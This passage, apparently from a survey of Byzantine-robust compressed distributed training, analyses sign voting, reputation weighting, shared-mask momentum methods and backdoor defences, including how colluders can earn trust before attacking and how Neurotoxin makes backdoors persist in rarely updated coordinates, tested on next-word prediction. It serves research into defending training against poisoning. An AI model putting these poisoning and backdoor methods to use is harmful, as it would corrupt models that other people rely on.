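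The listed settings include momentum of 0.9, which the theorem doesn't cover. If the gradient changes slowly, this much momentum reduces noise by a factof about 4.4, as a batch 19 times larger would. Each worker's batch of 512 was also almost a quarter of its 2,222 images. The momentum and the large batch both make the signs more accurate, which helps explain how the vote withstood 13 attackers among 27 workers. By the table above, withstanding 13 perfect colluders would require honest workers to have a sign accuracy of 96.4%. But a model can still improve if honest workers lose the vote on many coordinates, as long as they win most of those with large gradients.

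Akoun and Meyer had found a similar benefit from momentum. On MNIST, signSGD became less accurate with more than 30% colluders, while Signum, the version with momentum, was about as accurate as distributed SGD even with close to 50%. Their attackers saw all the honest workers' signs but tried only to produce a tie, which leaves a parameter unchanged. Sending the wrong sign would have moved it in the wrong direction, so this test too did not use the strongest attack.

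### Weighting votes by reliability

A plain vote treats all workers alike, although the server could learn from their past votes which ones are reliable. Park and Lee (2024), in *SignSGD with Federated Defense*, use this record to exploit attackers' votes instead of discarding them. Each round has three steps:

1. The server multiplies each worker's sign by a weight wᵢ, adds up the results and takes the sign of the total. All weights start at 1.
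2. It updates q̂ᵢ, the fraction of past votes in which worker i disagreed with the server's result. In an initial phase of 50 to 500 rounds, this covers all coordinates together. Later, the server keeps a separate estimate for each coordinate.
3. It sets the new weight to wᵢ = ln((1 − q̂ᵢ)/q̂ᵢ).

A worker that disagrees 40% of the time has a weight of 0.41, and one that disagrees half the time has a weight of zero. An inverter that disagrees 60% of the time has a weight of −0.41, so the server reverses its votes, making them as useful as an honest worker's. If the server knew the true error rates and workers erred independently, this weighting would be the best way to combine the votes.

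The same weights help when honest workers differ in accuracy. *SignSGD with Federated Voting* (Park, Poor and Lee, 2024) studies the case where some devices use much larger batches than others, which can make the plain vote fail. For a gradient of 0.05σ and normal noise, a worker with a batch of 16 gets the sign right 58% of the time, and one with a batch of 1,024 gets it right 95% of the time. The ideal weights are 0.32 and 2.85, so the second worker's vote counts about nine times as much.

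Park and Lee tested their defence with 15 workers that all had similar data. With up to seven inverters, the defence was almost as accurate as without an attack, while the plain vote became less accurate as the number of inverters grew. The defence failed with nine inverters, which formed a majority. Attackers that flip each sign with a fixed probability do the most harm when that probability is one half, because their votes are then random and contain no information to exploit. The model still learned with both methods when 12 of the 15 workers voted randomly, since random votes tend to cancel out.

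On MNIST under a Gaussian-noise attack, the sign methods needed about 30 times less traffic than MultiKrum with full gradients to reach the same accuracy, and about 10 times less than MultiKrum with TopK at 10%. The plain vote did as well as the weighted one here, so this saving comes from sending signs rather than from weighting the votes.

### Attackers that win or earn trust

Park and Lee claim that the number of attackers doesn't affect the convergence rate as long as they are a minority, but their theorem assumes that each estimated weight is close to the correct one. The server can't check this because it compares votes with its own result, not with the true gradient. Yue, Jin and colleagues also treat the winning vote as correct when they score clients in *Federated Learning via Plurality Vote* (2021), assuming that at least half are honest.

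The weighted vote fails if colluders win the first votes. In the example with seven colluders among 27 workers and p = 0.6, the first result is wrong in 75% of coordinates, so the colluders agree with it 75% of the time and honest workers only about 52% of the time. The new weights are 1.10 for each colluder and 0.08 for each honest worker, so the seven colluders outweigh all 20 honest workers and control every later vote. Like the plain vote, the weighted vote therefore works only if the fraction of colluders is below 1 − 1/(2p) at the start.

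If the colluders are below this threshold, the same attack helps the server. A colluder that always sends the wrong sign soon gets a large negative weight, so the server reverses its vote and always gets the correct sign. A clever attacker would avoid this by sending correct signs at first.

An attacker that sees all honest messages can predict the server's result and vote for it until its estimated error rate is 0.1%. Its weight is then 6.9, equal to the combined weight of 17 honest workers with an estimated error rate of 40% each. If it then starts sending wrong signs, it wins about 99% of votes against 26 such workers. The server counts these wins as correct votes, so the attacker keeps its weight. A cap on the weights would limit the damage, but Park and Lee's formula has none.

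An attacker can gain influence by voting honestly at first and attacking later, because the server averages over all past rounds and counts old votes as much as new ones. After 1,000 honest rounds with an error rate of 40%, an attacker can invert its signs for another 1,000 rounds before its weight reaches zero, assuming that the server's results are correct. A colluder that always votes wrongly after the same honest period reaches zero weight in 200 rounds. Park and Lee kept the same attackers and the same flipping probability throughout each run, so their experiments don't test this strategy.

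Giving recent behaviour more weight would shorten the delay. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Framework with Post-Quantum Secure Aggregation* (2026) describes a test of reputation scores in a system that doesn't use sign votes. A fifth of the clients began reversing their gradients in round 10, and their scores fell from 1.0 to below 0.3 by round 30. Some scores recovered briefly around rounds 40 to 50, when the attackers sent honest updates. The server kept 90% of the old score in each round, which slowed this recovery. At that rate, only about 12% of an old score remains after 20 rounds, so good and bad records both fade quickly.

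## 2025 and 2026: shared masks, momentum and repeated gradients

Under a robust aggregation rule, attackers can do damage in proportion to how much the honest messages differ, and compression makes them differ more. Several methods from 2025 and 2026 therefore try to make honest messages more alike by having workers send the same gradient coordinates, average their gradients over many rounds, or compute some of the same gradients.

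### One random mask for all workers

Suppose two honest workers have the same gradient, (1, 1, 1, 1), and each sends two of the four coordinates, multiplied by 2. If they choose the coordinates separately, the server may receive (2, 2, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 2, 2). The squared distance between these messages is 16, although the workers' gradients are identical. If both must send the first two coordinates, their messages are the same.

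Gupta and colleagues built an algorithm on this idea, called RoSDHB (robust sparsified distributed heavy-ball). The server keeps a momentum vector mᵢ for each worker, which starts at zero. One round has five steps:

1. The server picks K of the d coordinates at random and sends this choice, called the mask, to all workers along with the parameters.
2. Each worker computes its gradient over all its data and sends the K values that the mask selects.
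3. The server multiplies the values by d/K and fills the other coordinates with zeros, which gives a vector g̃ᵢ for each worker.
4. It updates each worker's momentum: mᵢ ← βmᵢ + (1 − β)g̃ᵢ.
5. It applies a robust rule to the momentum vectors and moves the model by −γ times the result.

With a shared mask, the difference between two workers' messages is the compressed difference between their gradients, so the expected spread of honest messages is at most d/K times the spread of the gradients. With separate masks, it grows with the length of the gradients. Suppose many honest workers each send a tenth of their coordinates, their average gradient has a squared length of 100, and the spread of their gradients is 1. The expected spread of their messages is then about 910 with separate masks and 10 with a shared one.

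Workers also don't need to send the indices of their coordinates, although separate random masks would allow this too if the server knew each worker's random seed. Gupta and colleagues suggest generating all masks from one common seed, which the server and workers exchange at the start. This would let attackers predict every later mask, but the proof assumes that each new mask is independent of everything before it. *Projected Penalty-Gradient Tracking for Communication-Efficient Byzantine-Resilient Federated Learning* (Dong, 2026) states this requirement explicitly for a related method, in which attackers may react to a mask but can't predict it. Sending a fresh seed in every round would meet the requirement and would add a few bytes of communication.

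### Why a shared mask needs momentum

With separate masks, the workers' compression errors partly cancel in the average. In the example, (2, 2, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 2, 2) average to (1, 1, 1, 1). With a shared mask, both workers send (2, 2, 0, 0), and so would any additional workers. The errors can then cancel only across rounds, as the mask changes. Momentum averages many rounds, which lets the errors cancel.

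Momentum also reduces the spread. For B = 0, a lemma by Gupta and colleagues implies that the expected spread of the honest momentum vectors settles at no more than

((1 − β) · d/K + β) · ζ²

If workers send a tenth of their coordinates, this is 10ζ² without momentum, 2.8ζ² at β = 0.8 and 1.09ζ² at β = 0.99. Strong momentum thus almost removes the effect of compression on the spread, but it can't remove the differences caused by the workers' data. According to *A Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Nesterov's Momentum* (2025), such differences make workers' momentum vectors drift apart, which can weaken or even break robust aggregation.

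Strong momentum responds slowly when the gradient changes, so training requires smaller steps. This is how compression slows down RoSDHB.

### Slower training, same residual error

Gupta and colleagues prove a bound for κB ≤ 1/7. With the largest learning rate the theorem allows, γ = K/(23,200dL), it is

E‖∇ℒ(θ̂)‖² ≤ [1,044,000 · (d/K) · L(ℒ₀ − ℒ\*)/T + 216κζ²] / (1 − κB)

where θ̂ is a random choice among the parameter vectors visited in T rounds and L is the curvature of the average honest loss. Compression affects only the first term. If workers send a tenth of their coordinates, the bound allows for ten times as many rounds, but the residual error stays the same. With the best possible robust rule, this residual error has the lowest achievable order.

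By this bound, however, compression doesn't reduce total traffic, because messages that are ten times shorter take ten times as many rounds. Evidence of any saving has to come from experiments.

The constants are also far from practical values. For d/K = 10, the theorem sets β so close to 1 that the momentum averages over about 19,000 rounds. The MNIST tests lasted 250 rounds and used β = 0.8, which averages over about five rounds.

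If B is above zero, meaning that workers differ more when the gradient is large, both terms are divided by 1 − κB. Gupta and colleagues conclude that compression and attackers then amplify each other, because extra attackers raise κ and the resulting increase in rounds is proportional to d/K. In the theorem, though, κB can't exceed 1/7, so this division raises the bound by at most a sixth. The cap on κB is more restrictive. With 3 attackers among 13 workers, no robust rule can guarantee a κ below 3/7, so B can be at most 1/3.

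### Where Byz-DASHA-PAGE has the better bound

Byz-DASHA-PAGE, the 2024 method in which workers send compressed changes in their gradients, has a residual error of the same order. To compare speeds, Gupta and colleagues adapted its theorem to full gradients and to the case that suits it best, in which all workers' gradients change identically when the model moves. For B = 0, the number of rounds then grows in proportion to

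1 + 4(d/K − 1)(1/√n + √κ)

compared with d/K for RoSDHB. Byz-DASHA-PAGE has the smaller factor if 1/√n + √κ is below ¼, which takes many workers and few attackers. The table gives both factors for d/K = 10 and the best possible κ.

| Workers | Attackers | RoSDHB | Byz-DASHA-PAGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 10 | 5.8 |
| 13 | 3 | 10 | 34.6 |

These factors show only how the bounds grow. The constants in front of them are about a million for RoSDHB and 2 for Byz-DASHA-PAGE, so the full bound for Byz-DASHA-PAGE is lower in both rows.

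RoSDHB's theorem applies to more problems because it requires only the average honest loss to be smooth, while the theorem for Byz-DASHA-PAGE also assumes a limit on how differently the workers' gradients may change. Gupta and colleagues give an example with two workers whose losses are Lθ²/2 + θ⁴/12 and Lθ²/2 − θ⁴/12. The θ⁴ terms cancel in the average, which is therefore smooth, but the difference between the two gradients changes ever faster as θ moves away from zero, so no such limit holds.

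RoSDHB also needs less memory on the workers, because the server stores the momentum. A worker keeps two vectors of length d instead of four, or about 88 MB instead of 176 MB for ResNet-18.

### Tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Gupta and colleagues compared the two algorithms using ten honest workers, one to five attackers and a server that aggregated with a trimmed mean. The attackers used inner-product manipulation and A Little Is Enough. Against RoSDHB, they chose the attack strength that pushed the server's result furthest from the honest average. On MNIST, the workers trained a network with about 12,000 parameters for 250 rounds, using full gradients. On CIFAR-10, they trained ResNet-18, with 11 million parameters, for 300 rounds with batches of 128.

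Under inner-product manipulation, RoSDHB reached over 92.5% accuracy on MNIST when workers sent at most a tenth of their coordinates, compared with about 88.5% for Byz-DASHA-PAGE. On CIFAR-10, RoSDHB reached over 70% and Byz-DASHA-PAGE about 44%. The gap widened with uneven data. In the most uneven MNIST test, with one attacker and a tenth of the coordinates, RoSDHB reached 93.7% and Byz-DASHA-PAGE 71.9%.

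The next table shows the rounds and the coordinates per worker needed to reach 85% on MNIST with one attacker, averaged over five runs.

| Share of coordinates sent | RoSDHB, rounds | RoSDHB, coordinates | Byz-DASHA-PAGE, rounds | Byz-DASHA-PAGE, coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10.6 | 125,000 | 19.6 | 232,000 |
| 50% | 10.8 | 64,000 | 95.3 | 563,000 |
| 30% | 12.0 | 43,000 | 109.2 | 388,000 |
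| 10% | 20.6 | 24,000 | 117.0 | 138,000 |
| 5% | 81.0 | 48,000 | 161.0 | 95,000 |

When both algorithms send 30% of the coordinates, RoSDHB needs 89% less traffic than Byz-DASHA-PAGE. Compression itself saves less than this, because Byz-DASHA-PAGE sends more coordinates in total at 30% than it does without compression. Compared with uncompressed RoSDHB, sending 30% saves 66% of the traffic. The best setting is 10%, which saves 81%. Sending 5% saves only 62%, because it takes many more rounds. The savings with three attackers are almost the same.

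The published traffic figures for CIFAR-10 don't include an uncompressed run. With one attacker, reducing the share from 75% to 25% cut the traffic needed to reach 40% accuracy from 238 million coordinates to 70 million. With three attackers, it fell from 567 million to 243 million.

In the same figures, going from one attacker to three on MNIST multiplied the number of rounds by 1.6 to 1.8 at every level of compression, so compression didn't make the extra attackers relatively more harmful. On CIFAR-10, the extra attackers did relatively more harm under heavier compression, multiplying the number of rounds by 2.4 when workers sent 75% of their coordinates and by 3.4 when they sent 25%.

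Part of RoSDHB's advantage has little to do with compression. It was almost twice as fast as Byz-DASHA-PAGE even without compression and with full gradients, a setting in which Byz-DASHA-PAGE is ordinary robust gradient descent without momentum. The learning rates also differed greatly. Gupta and colleagues tuned both algorithms without attackers, and at 30% they chose 0.4 for RoSDHB and 0.008 for Byz-DASHA-PAGE. The next higher value they tried for Byz-DASHA-PAGE was 0.04, so a value in between might have narrowed the gap.

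The CIFAR-10 runs were also short. Ten workers with batches of 128 process the training set fewer than eight times in 300 rounds, and 70% accuracy is well below what a fully trained ResNet-18 reaches, which is over 90%. The tests therefore measure early progress better than final accuracy. They also use minibatch gradients, while the theory covers only full gradients.

### Double momentum with error feedback

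Li, Liu and Yi (2026), in *Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication*, do cover small batches in their theory. Their algorithm, Byz-DM21, works with biased compressors such as TopK. As in Byz-EF21, the worker and the server both hold a copy gᵢ of the worker's gradient estimate, and the worker sends compressed corrections to it. The estimate now comes from two running averages, v and u. In each round, a worker does the following:

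1. Compute a gradient on a small batch and add it to the first average: v ← βv + (1 − β) · gradient.
2. Average the averages: u ← βu + (1 − β)v.
3. Send C(u − gᵢ), which both the worker and the server add to gᵢ.

The server applies a robust rule to the copies.

Li, Liu and Yi show that the second average can halve the remaining noise. At β = 0.9, which they use in most tests, one average leaves 5.3% of the variance of a single gradient's noise, while two leave 2.6%. But the second average also doubles the gradients' average age, from 9 rounds in v to 18 in u. A single average with β = 0.947 would have the same average age as u and leave 2.7% of the variance, so the second average reduces noise barely more than a longer single one.

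The more important benefit is probably that u changes smoothly. At β = 0.9, a new gradient enters v with a weight of 10% but u with a weight of only 1%, so less fresh noise reaches the compressor. This also improves the theory. A noise term that was proportional to (1 − β)²/α in Byz-EF21-SGDM, an earlier version with one average, is now proportional to (1 − β)⁴/α, where α is the contraction constant.

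Byz-DM21 needs on the order of 1/ε⁴ rounds to bring the gradient's length down to ε, so halving it takes 16 times as many rounds. Compression affects only terms that grow more slowly, so its effect on speed fades as ε shrinks. Byz-VR-DM21, a variant with variance reduction, changes the first step to

v ← new gradient + β(v − old gradient)

where the worker computes both gradients on the same batch, one at the new parameters and one at the previous ones. This brings the number of rounds down to the order of 1/ε³, so halving the gradient takes 8 times as many. Each round requires two gradients, but never a pass over the full dataset.

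Li, Liu and Yi state that both algorithms end closer to the solution than Byz-EF21, because the residual error is proportional to κ instead of κ + √κ. With the constants included, however, their bound is 32κζ² and Byz-EF21's is about (4κ + 2√κ)ζ², so theirs is lower only if κ is below about 0.005. No robust rule can have a κ that small unless attackers make up less than about 0.5% of the workers.

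According to the Byz-DM21 paper, adding workers also speeds up the method when there are no attackers. But the paper's theorem contains a noise term proportional to κ + 1, which doesn't shrink as workers are added, even if κ = 0. The bound listed there for Byz-EF21-SGDM has κ instead of κ + 1, so it does improve with more workers when κ = 0.

### Tests with 8 attackers among 20 workers

In their main tests, Li, Liu and Yi made 8 of 20 workers Byzantine. Workers sent a tenth of their coordinates, using TopK for the error-feedback methods and RandK for the others. The table gives accuracies in percent for ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, with the server using nearest-neighbour mixing and the geometric median. BR-DIANA is a version of BROADCAST without SAGA.

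| Data and method | A Little Is Enough | Inner-product manipulation | Label flipping | Sign flipping | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even: BR-DIANA | 65.9 | 61.0 | 52.0 | 51.6 | 67.6 |
| Even: Byz-VR-MARINA | 50.8 | 42.9 | 69.0 | 69.6 | 71.1 |
| Even: Byz-EF21-SGDM | 64.1 | 64.9 | 72.8 | 80.1 | 80.9 |
| Even: Byz-DM21 | 63.5 | 64.3 | 66.0 | 78.4 | 80.1 |
| Even: Byz-VR-DM21 | 68.6 | 66.2 | 73.3 | 81.2 | 82.3 |
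| Uneven: BR-DIANA | 60.5 | 59.3 | 48.5 | 48.0 | 62.3 |
| Uneven: Byz-VR-MARINA | 42.8 | 26.8 | 51.7 | 63.1 | 64.2 |
| Uneven: Byz-EF21-SGDM | 20.2 | 27.4 | 66.1 | 65.3 | 72.6 |
| Uneven: Byz-DM21 | 55.8 | 55.6 | 57.1 | 68.1 | 75.8 |
| Uneven: Byz-VR-DM21 | 59.4 | 61.4 | 64.2 | 70.5 | 79.0 |

The second average didn't help with even data, where Byz-DM21 was slightly worse than Byz-EF21-SGDM under three attacks and clearly worse under label flipping. With uneven data, it prevented a collapse under the two attacks that exploit variation among honest workers. Byz-EF21-SGDM's accuracy fell to 20% and 27% under those attacks. On FEMNIST, a set of handwritten letters and digits, Byz-DM21 was 1 to 7 points more accurate than Byz-EF21-SGDM under attack when both used the same aggregation. Byz-VR-DM21 was the most consistent method overall.

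All the momentum methods used β = 0.9, so Byz-DM21 averaged over about twice as many rounds as Byz-EF21-SGDM. Testing Byz-EF21-SGDM with a larger β would show whether Byz-DM21's second average is necessary. The accuracies are the highest that each method reached at any point in a run, which favours methods whose accuracy fluctuates. The tests include no uncompressed runs, so they don't show how much compression reduces accuracy or traffic.

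### Repeated gradients in compressed messages

Momentum can't remove the residual error that comes from workers having different data. Li, Allouah and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust and Communication-Efficient Distributed Training*, reduce these differences by repeating computation, as Election Coding did for sign votes. In their method, Com-LAD, all n workers hold the entire dataset, divided into n subsets. One round has four steps:

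1. The server randomly assigns r subsets to each worker, so that r workers process each subset.
2. Each worker computes the gradients of its r subsets and averages them.
3. It compresses this average with an unbiased compressor and sends it.
4. The server applies a robust rule to the compressed averages.

Workers repeat only the gradient computations. Each still sends a single compressed vector, so messages don't get longer as r grows.

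Suppose three subsets have gradients of +1, +1 and −10. With r = 1, the spread of the three workers' gradients is 26.9. With r = 2, the workers' averages are 1, −4.5 and −4.5. The overall mean is still −2.67, but the spread falls to 6.7. In general, repetition multiplies the expected squared distance between a worker's average and the overall mean by

(n − r) / (r(n − 1))

For 100 workers, this factor is 0.33 at r = 3, 0.09 at r = 10 and 0.04 at r = 20. It reaches zero at r = 100, when every worker processes all the data.

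The benefit is close to that of a batch r times larger. Since the server reassigns the subsets at random each round, the differences between workers are sampling noise, which momentum could also reduce. Com-LAD avoids using past messages because the set of Byzantine workers may change from round to round. For the same reason, Li, Allouah and colleagues didn't compare it with Byz-VR-MARINA or Byz-DASHA-PAGE.

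Repetition doesn't remove compression noise, because each worker compresses its average separately. The theorem therefore allows very little compression. For 100 workers, 30 of them Byzantine, r = 3 and the best possible robust rule, ω must be below 0.006. With RandK, workers would have to send over 99% of their coordinates. In the test with these numbers, they sent 30%, which gives ω = 2.3. Even at r = 100, they would have to send about 75% to satisfy the theorem.

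In small tests, Li, Allouah and colleagues trained a linear regression with 100 parameters on 100 examples, one per subset, while attackers multiplied their messages by −2. With 20 attackers and no compression, computing 20 gradients per worker (r = 20) nearly matched the results of DRACO, which recovers the exact gradient but needs 41 gradients per worker.

With compression, 30 attackers and r = 3, repetition improved the trimmed mean both with and without nearest-neighbour mixing. Norm filtering slightly outperformed Com-LAD with only a trimmed mean, but Com-LAD with mixing performed best. Neither the trimming parameter (0.1) nor the filtering parameter (0.2) matched the fraction of Byzantine workers (0.3).

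Setting r = 3 triples the number of gradients each worker computes, although Li, Allouah and colleagues call the extra computation negligible. Every worker also needs access to all the data, which rules out most federated learning.

### Choosing the shared mask from the data

A random mask can miss the largest coordinates. In November 2026, Dong proposed FRPG-CS, in which the workers help choose a shared mask. As in RSA, each worker trains its own model, and a penalty of weight λ keeps it close to the server's. The worker influences the server's model through the gradient of this penalty, whose length is at most λ.

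Workers send compressed changes in their pull, and the server adds them up in a separate vector for each worker. Whenever a worker's accumulated vector grows longer than λ, the server shortens it to length λ. Limiting the size of each message wouldn't be enough, because an attacker could build up a huge vector over many rounds. With the accumulated vector limited, each attacker's influence has the same limit under any contractive compressor, and the attackers' contribution to the error bound doesn't depend on the compression.

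To choose the mask, the server divides the coordinates into m blocks. Each worker reports the squared length of its change in every block. The server caps these values, takes a trimmed mean for each block and selects the s blocks with the highest means. It then adds R random blocks from the rest.

The random blocks are necessary because attackers can manipulate the ranking. Even without attackers, a worker whose change lies in a block that matters little to the others might never get to send it. The guarantee relies on the random blocks alone, with a contraction constant of

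α = R/(m − s)

A mask of ten random blocks out of 100 has α = 0.1, while one of five ranked and five random blocks has α = 0.053. Ranking therefore weakens the worst-case guarantee, but it can still help when a few blocks hold most of the change. It also adds m numbers to every worker's message.

Dong's theorem holds without an honest majority, but only for strongly convex losses, so it doesn't apply to neural networks. Choosing λ involves the same trade-off between robustness and accuracy as in RSA.

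In tests on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, FRPG-CS and a variant in which workers skip small updates were the most accurate of twelve methods under the Min-Max attack. In this attack, the attackers send a vector as far from the honest average as possible while keeping its distance from every honest message within the largest distance between any two honest messages. Without an attack, a method with compressed momentum was more accurate, and a method in which workers take several local steps between messages used less traffic overall.

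## 2021 to 2026: sparse updates under backdoor attack and in open training runs

Convergence theorems for compressed training show that the honest workers' gradient becomes small, but a model can meet that standard and still misbehave on a few inputs an attacker has chosen. Most of the theorems also assume that attackers are a minority of the workers, which nobody can guarantee when anyone may join under any number of names. Since 2021, researchers have tested compressed training against backdoor attacks and in open training runs, producing far more experiments than proofs.

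### SparseFed: changing only the largest coordinates

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that an attacker trains into a model, such as giving certain images the wrong label. The model otherwise works normally, so its accuracy on ordinary test data is little help in detecting the backdoor. *SparseFed* (Panda, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2021) proposed a defence for training on thousands of phones. Each phone takes part only once, so the server can't learn which ones are reliable, and the phones' data differ so much that honest updates often look like outliers.

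One round of SparseFed has four steps:

1. Each selected device trains on its own data and sends the change in its parameters, shortened to length L if it is longer.
2. The server averages these updates, applies momentum and adds the result to a stored error vector.
3. It changes only the K parameters with the largest entries in this sum (TopK).
4. It keeps the other entries as the new stored error.

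An attacker has a different goal from the honest devices, so it needs to change different coordinates. To get these into the top K, it has to send large values, which the length limit prevents. The defense needs both top-K selection and the length limit. In tests without the limit, attackers scaled up their updates and planted every wrong label they wanted, and the limit alone didn't stop colluding attackers.

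Error feedback weakens this argument because step 4 stores the attackers' entries along with the honest ones. If attackers push the same coordinates round after round, their stored entries can grow until they reach the top K, unless honest updates cancel them.

Panda and colleagues also bound the distance r between the model trained under attack and the model that the same run would have produced without attackers. In each round, the bound grows as follows:

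r ← (1 + 2γKc) · r + γ(ρ + 2s)

Here γ is the learning rate, ρ bounds the attackers' total contribution, s bounds what TopK leaves out, and c measures how fast the gradient changes with the model. Without TopK, d replaces 2K and s is zero. A one-layer network has c = ¼, so with K = 1,000 and γ = 0.1 the bound can grow 51-fold per round, compared with about 164,000-fold without TopK for a network of 6.6 million parameters. The theorem covers colluding attackers, but after 2,400 rounds of 51-fold growth the bound is too large to guarantee anything in practice. The paper's closed formula for the final distance is also too small for learning rates below 1. For a single parameter with loss −θ²/2, 1,000 rounds at a rate of 0.01 can produce twice the distance the formula gives.

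The evidence for SparseFed therefore comes from experiments. On CIFAR and Fashion-MNIST, 2% of the devices were malicious. All attackers in a round sent the same update, and they tried to plant 500 wrong labels. On FEMNIST, they tried to make the model read every 7 as a 1. The table gives the percentage of these attempts that succeeded. Bulyan is a robust rule that combines Krum with a trimmed mean. All four defences include the length limit.

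| Defence | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Fashion-MNIST | FEMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length limit only | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Trimmed mean | 44.6 | 81.4 | 100 | no convergence |
| Bulyan | 36.2 | 81.8 | 100 | no convergence |
| SparseFed | 4.6 | 23 | 2.2 | 2.9 |

SparseFed's result for CIFAR-10 depends on the settings. In another test with the same share of attackers, the model still learned 25.6% of the wrong labels. The difference probably comes from L, the limit on an update's length. Honest updates shrink with the learning rate late in training, but an attacker can still send one of length L, so Panda and colleagues recommend lowering L along with the learning rate.

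An attacker that knew in advance which coordinates would reach the top K did only negligibly better than one that didn't.

SparseFed reduces accuracy by more than the 1% stated in the paper's introduction. Without attackers, the CIFAR-10 model reached 90% with no defence, 88% with the length limit, and 87% with SparseFed at K = 50,000. Accuracy fell to 83% at K = 5,000 and 80% at K = 1,000, which the paper gives as its usual settings for this network.

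Devices in SparseFed send full updates, because the server needs them to find the largest coordinates of their average. A variant based on an earlier method, FetchSGD, has each device instead send a sketch, a compact summary from which the server can recover large entries. Adding up the sketches gives a sketch of the summed updates, so the server can still apply TopK to the total. This variant cut communication about tenfold and mitigated the attack.

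### Backdoors where honest clients rarely train

Honest training usually erases a backdoor soon after the attacker leaves, because honest updates overwrite the parameters that carry it. *Neurotoxin* (Zhang, Panda and colleagues, 2022) showed that a backdoor lasts longer when it sits in coordinates that honest clients rarely change. Many coordinates fit this description, because a few account for most of a typical gradient's norm.

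In a test on next-word prediction with Reddit posts, an ordinary backdoor's success rate fell below 50% after 11 rounds, while a Neurotoxin backdoor's stayed above 50% for 67 rounds. In most of the ten language and image tasks, Neurotoxin made backdoors last two to five times as long. The attackers supplied at most about 1% of all updates, and the server limited the length of each update throughout.

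When Zhang and colleagues tested SparseFed against Neurotoxin on the Reddit task, it weakened the attack but did not stop it, even though SparseFed's server changes only the largest coordinates and Neurotoxin avoids those. The stored error may be the reason, because in coordinates where honest clients send little, nothing cancels what the attacker has left there.

Random noise also disturbs the coordinates that honest updates rarely change, where Neurotoxin places its backdoor. When the server added a small amount of noise to every parameter, Neurotoxin's backdoor lasted 41 rounds instead of 70, while an ordinary one lasted 13 instead of 17. The ordinary backdoor lost less because honest updates were already disturbing it.

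### Federated Rank Learning: voting with rankings

Limiting an update's length still leaves an attacker infinitely many vectors to choose from. Mozaffari, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2021), in *FRL*, reduce the choice by having clients send rankings. In Federated Rank Learning (FRL), all clients generate the same random network from a shared seed, and its weights never change. Training only decides which connections to keep, because a large random network contains smaller networks that work well. One round has three steps:

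1. Each client starts from the current global ranking and uses its own data to adjust a score for every connection.
2. It sorts the connections in each layer by score and sends the order.
3. The server adds up each connection's positions in the clients' rankings and sorts the totals into a new global ranking. The model consists of the top half of each layer.

Suppose a layer has six connections and the positions from three clients add up to 2, 12, 3, 11, 8 and 9. The model then keeps the second, fourth and sixth connections.

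Mozaffari and colleagues argue that this is robust because each client has a single vote. But adding up positions gives a client more than one vote on a single connection. Suppose nine honest clients each rank connection A one place above connection B, giving A a nine-point lead, and the cutoff falls between them. In a layer with 1,000 connections, one attacker can rank B first and A last, which gives B 999 more points than A and reverses the result.

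The proof by Mozaffari and colleagues covers a simpler rule, in which clients vote yes or no on each connection and attackers vote the opposite of what their own data suggest. The margin in the proof is proportional to (1 − 2φ)(p − ½), where p is the probability that an honest client votes for a good connection. This is the same margin as for blind attackers in signSGD with majority vote. The researchers say the bound also holds for the real rule, but it doesn't cover attackers that concentrate on connections near the cutoff.

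The FRL experiments used 1,000 clients, 25 of which took part in each round. The table gives the traffic per client per round and the CIFAR-10 accuracy in percent.

| Method | Upload | Download | No attackers | 10% malicious | 20% malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 20.1 MB | 20.1 MB | 85.4 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Trimmed mean | 20.1 MB | 20.1 MB | 84.9 | 56.3 | 20.5 |
| signSGD | 0.63 MB | 20.1 MB | 79.1 | 39.7 | 10.0 |
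| FRL | 13.1 MB | 13.1 MB | 85.3 | 79.0 | 69.5 |
| FRL, top half of ranking only | 6.5 MB | 13.1 MB | 77.6 | 41.7 | 39.7 |

FRL reduces traffic by only 35%, and its uploads are 21 times as large as signSGD's. In this setting, the signSGD server can no longer send short replies, because a client that missed earlier rounds needs the full parameters. Sending half of each ranking reduces FRL's traffic further but loses much of its robustness.

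The attack on FRL in these tests reversed the whole ranking, which Mozaffari and colleagues considered the worst case. *Not All Edges are Equally Robust* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a much stronger attack that concentrates on connections near the cutoff. The attackers made up 20% of the clients and didn't see the honest rankings. On CIFAR-10, the new attack cut accuracy from 85% to about 24%, while reversing the ranking cut it to 73%. A simple noise attack did three times as much damage there as reversing the ranking. On four datasets, the new attack removed 51% to 72% of the model's accuracy, and combining FRL with any of seven robust rules still left a loss of at least 40%.

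### Small messages for large language models

The gradient of a language model with 72 billion parameters takes 288 GB at 32 bits per coordinate, so training over home or office internet connections depends on compression. In *DeMo* (Peng, Quesnelle and Kingma, 2024), each worker keeps its own momentum vector, divides it into chunks, applies a cosine transform similar to the one in JPEG images, and sends only the largest coefficients. It then subtracts what it sent from the momentum, which therefore also stores the unsent remainder for error feedback.

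*Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues, 2025) introduces SparseLoCo, which also sends messages less often. Each worker takes 15 or more training steps alone, computes the total change in its parameters, and adds the stored error, shrunk by 5%. It then sends the largest entries of the result at two bits each. The table compares the methods on a model with 512 million parameters and eight workers. DiLoCo is an earlier method that also takes 15 local steps but sends every coordinate, and AdamW is a variant of Adam. The totals are message size times number of messages.

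| Method | Coordinates sent | One message | Messages | Total per worker | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW, synchronised at every step | 100% | 1,020 MB | 2,445 | 2,500 GB | 2.69 |
| DiLoCo | 100% | 512 MB | 163 | 84 GB | 2.76 |
| DeMo | 0.78% | 10 MB | 2,445 | 24 GB | 2.83 |
| SparseLoCo | 0.78% | 5.5 MB | 163 | 0.9 GB | 2.79 |
| SparseLoCo | 3.12% | 17 MB | 163 | 2.8 GB | 2.70 |

SparseLoCo sent 3.12% of the coordinates and almost matched AdamW with about 900 times less traffic. It also beat DiLoCo, apparently because the stored error acts as momentum. SparseLoCo wasn't designed for security, and it takes a plain average of the messages, which offers no protection against attackers.

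### Gauntlet: normalizing, scoring and paying strangers

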